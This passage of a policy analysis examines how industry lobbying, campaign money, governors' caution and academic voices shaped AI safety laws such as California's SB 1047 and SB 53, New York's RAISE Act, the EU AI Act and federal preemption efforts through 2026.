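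Dür and colleagues found the same advantage for business in quieter settings. On their scale from −100 to 100, business lobbyists averaged about 10 on issues with little conflict and −9 on issues with a lot of it. They averaged 24 where the European Parliament was mostly only consulted, and −3 where it shared the power to legislate. In both a governor's office and the Council of the EU, executives decide with fewer groups involved, though the two institutions differ.

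### Five explanations for the weaker American laws

Several things could have led a governor to prefer a weaker law, and they often happened together.

| Possible cause | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, cut in 2025 | RAISE Act, rewritten in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor's own caution | Newsom voiced doubts in May, before most letters | The last cuts came from talks that included his administration | Hochul changes about one bill in seven |
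| Campaign money | No AI super PAC yet | Leading the Future started weeks before the last cuts | Ads against the bill's sponsor began shortly before news of the changes |
| Threat of federal override | Newsom rejected the argument that only Washington should act | The Senate had just voted down a ban on state laws | Trump signed an order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed |
| Fear of losing companies | Developers and investors warned of it | Business groups still opposed the bill | Opponents warned of lost jobs |
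| Academic voice | Prominent scholars on both sides | The governor's panel called outside checks essential | Hinton in favour, one named professor and unnamed "experts" against |

The academic opponents probably mattered most in the case of SB 1047, because members of Congress repeated arguments from Li's article and Newsom adopted one of its objections. But Newsom had already shown reluctance to sign the bill, and the companies would have opposed it without Li. Her article may have changed his mind or given him a respectable explanation for a decision he was already inclined to make, and his veto message is consistent with both.

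SB 53 is better evidence of academic influence, which in this case strengthened the rules. Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports to the bill three weeks after the expert panel published its report, and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed the advice of a panel he had appointed. The scholars could put subjects on the agenda, but they could not keep the audit requirement in the bill because others controlled the final negotiations.

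Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, blames campaign money for what happened to it. According to Fox News, he told Rolling Stone that when he saw a super PAC's campaign against him, he thought "this is a message to the governor". Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reported that Think Big, an arm of Leading the Future, spent $118,350 against Bores in one week, and that news of Governor Hochul's possible changes to the act came soon after.

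The timing fits his explanation but does not prove it. In October, before those ads, Transformer reported that insiders thought a veto was unlikely but feared the bill would be weakened. Leading the Future had existed since August, so Hochul could have anticipated its spending, but she was in the habit of rewriting bills before the super PAC existed.

Governor Hochul copied most of the text of California's SB 53 into the rewritten bill, though she could have weakened the bill in many other ways if she had wanted to placate donors. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, a business group that had opposed the bill, told Fox News that matching California would "help create a de facto national standard". That goal explains the form of the new law better than fear of a super PAC does. But companies already preparing to comply with SB 53 would have asked for the same thing, so the copying doesn't show whose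 idea it was.

The federal threat is a weaker explanation for the rewrite. News of the rewrite came out before President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, so the order cannot have caused it, though Hochul may have expected such an order. She then signed a safety law despite the order.

The EU's 2023 deal on the AI Act shows that a safety rule can be weakened without academic opposition or American-style campaign money. Negotiators cut the duties on foundation models after France, Germany and Italy took up their own startups' argument. No super PAC was involved, nobody threatened to override the Act, and most of the academics who spoke up wanted stricter rules.

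All four cases had determined company opposition and at least one government leader who was receptive to it. This does not prove that the companies caused the cuts, because there is no comparable case without company opposition.

### How much each side spent

The university-linked campaign was tiny beside the others.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Ads against the RAISE Act, late 2025 | $17,000 to $25,000 |
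| American Innovators Network | Lobbying firms and ads against AI rules in New York, 2025 | At least $300,000 |
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Opposing Bores's campaign for Congress | $8.2 million |
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | All 50 races they entered, including his | $37.6 million |
| Anthropic | Gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules | $20 million |

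The spending against Bores was about 330 to 480 times the Alliance's advertising budget, so if advertising weakened the RAISE Act, the Alliance's ads were a very small part of that advertising. The universities' names could have mattered only through the Alliance's letter and campaign page, which cost almost nothing. Li's article also cost little, and it probably reached more decision-makers than any advertisement about SB 1047.

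Reports often describe Leading the Future as a $100 million operation, and Fox News wrote that Bores described himself as the target of a $100 million ad campaign. Filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show that the network's committees raised less, $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million of that, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, so four people supplied about 93% of the money. The full total could be higher because an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

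Most of the ads made no argument about AI. According to the Texas Tribune, one that helped a Republican win a Texas nomination called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. Polls show most voters are sceptical of AI, so a campaign has little reason to bring it up.

Specialists in campaign finance disagree about what such money buys. Paul Jorgensen of the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley told the Tribune that it would "absolutely" influence how Congress decides on AI. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin thinks the groups look for candidates who already agree with them, in order "to elect kindred spirits". Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, raised a third possibility, that politicians who received nothing may still fear angering the industry. Bores's complaint about Hochul depends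 on this third mechanism, which is the hardest to detect because the politician need not receive any money or advertising.

### Where the industry side lost

The companies' largest defeats came over federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, Broadband Breakfast reports. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the measure was clearly going to fail.

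Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the ban on state AI laws. Mahoney and Baumgartner found in 2015 that coalitions including government officials tend to succeed in Congress, and this one had officials from both parties. Some university research centres also signed a letter against the ban. But the state officials were defending their own power to legislate, so senators could oppose the ban without deciding whether AI rules harm research.

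President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of their federal broadband grants. At the signing he complained that companies need "50 different approvals from 50 different states". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop New York, Connecticut or Illinois from adopting new AI laws.

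In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA had supported the case for one by counting 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, though it found that only 131 of them became law.

Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. His opposition had helped stop AI bills in 2024 and 2025, so a change in his position more likely explains the 2026 outcome than the strength of the lobbying. CCIA made the request in its own name, and there is no sign that scholars on either side decided the outcome.

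A June 2026 draft bill by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would have undergone audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

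The sponsors took the part on frontier models out of the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte still presented it as a way to protect the public "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Its preemption clause was narrower than the draft's three-year freeze, and Trahan's outline of 19 November turned the clause into a floor that states could exceed.

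The change has two plausible causes. Safety and consumer groups had asked for a floor in a September letter, which no university signed. Then on 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, which strengthened Trahan's position for the next session. She had already narrowed the clause in July, before the election, so the groups' pressure probably mattered, but the outline appeared only 16 days after the election.

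Bores lost the Democratic primary in his Manhattan district to Micah Lasher. His defeat is weak evidence that industry money decides elections, because he had rich supporters too. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent heavily for him. The PAC had received nearly $10 million in one quarter from Public First Action, the group to which Anthropic had given $20 million. Voters may also have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

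The general election went worse for the industry's groups. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that they had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats would probably have won without either side's money. The result still matters for AI law because the industry must now seek preemption from a less sympathetic majority in Congress.

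The bias towards existing policy that Baumgartner and colleagues found explains much of this record. Companies trying to prevent a state law needed only one reluctant governor to block or weaken it, but to get Congress to override state laws, they had to win over both chambers, and any large group of objectors could stop them. Connecticut is an exception, because companies there were defending existing policy and lost. The bias is also likely to make things difficult for supporters of the FRONTIER Act, who need Congress to pass a new law.

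Academics played a visible part in the outcome in California, on both sides, and a marginal part in New York. State officials, Democratic legislators, advocacy groups and voters brought about the industry's defeats, with little sign of academic involvement. We cannot estimate precisely from this comparison how much scholars' opposition weakened any law.

### Records that would show more

The most useful evidence of how much these coalitions changed the rules would be dated, marked-up drafts. Bores gave the leading AI companies two drafts of the RAISE Act before he introduced it. He told Transformer that some replied with substantive feedback, while certain venture capital groups offered no edits and later paid for campaigns against the bill. The companies' replies would show which clauses they were willing to accept before the public fight began.

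The important documents for the rewrite are the drafts that Hochul's office wrote in late 2025 and any wording that outsiders sent it. If a company asked her to delete the ban on releasing dangerous models before her staff first left it out of a draft, the company probably had influence. If her staff left it out before any company asked, her own caution is the better explanation. California's legislature could answer the same question about the audits in SB 53 by releasing the correspondence it has withheld.

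New York's disclosure rules already reveal more than most. They let the publication Transformer read an agreement in which a lobbying firm, J Strategies, promised the American Innovators Network "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". A list of the recruits would show whether any were academics and whether they knew who was paying.

The AI Alliance could publish the minutes of its policy group and say which universities saw the letter to New York's legislators before it went out. Build American AI and Public First Action could name their donors. A politician's calendar and her staff's emails from the weeks when the text changed might reveal private fears that donor lists would not.
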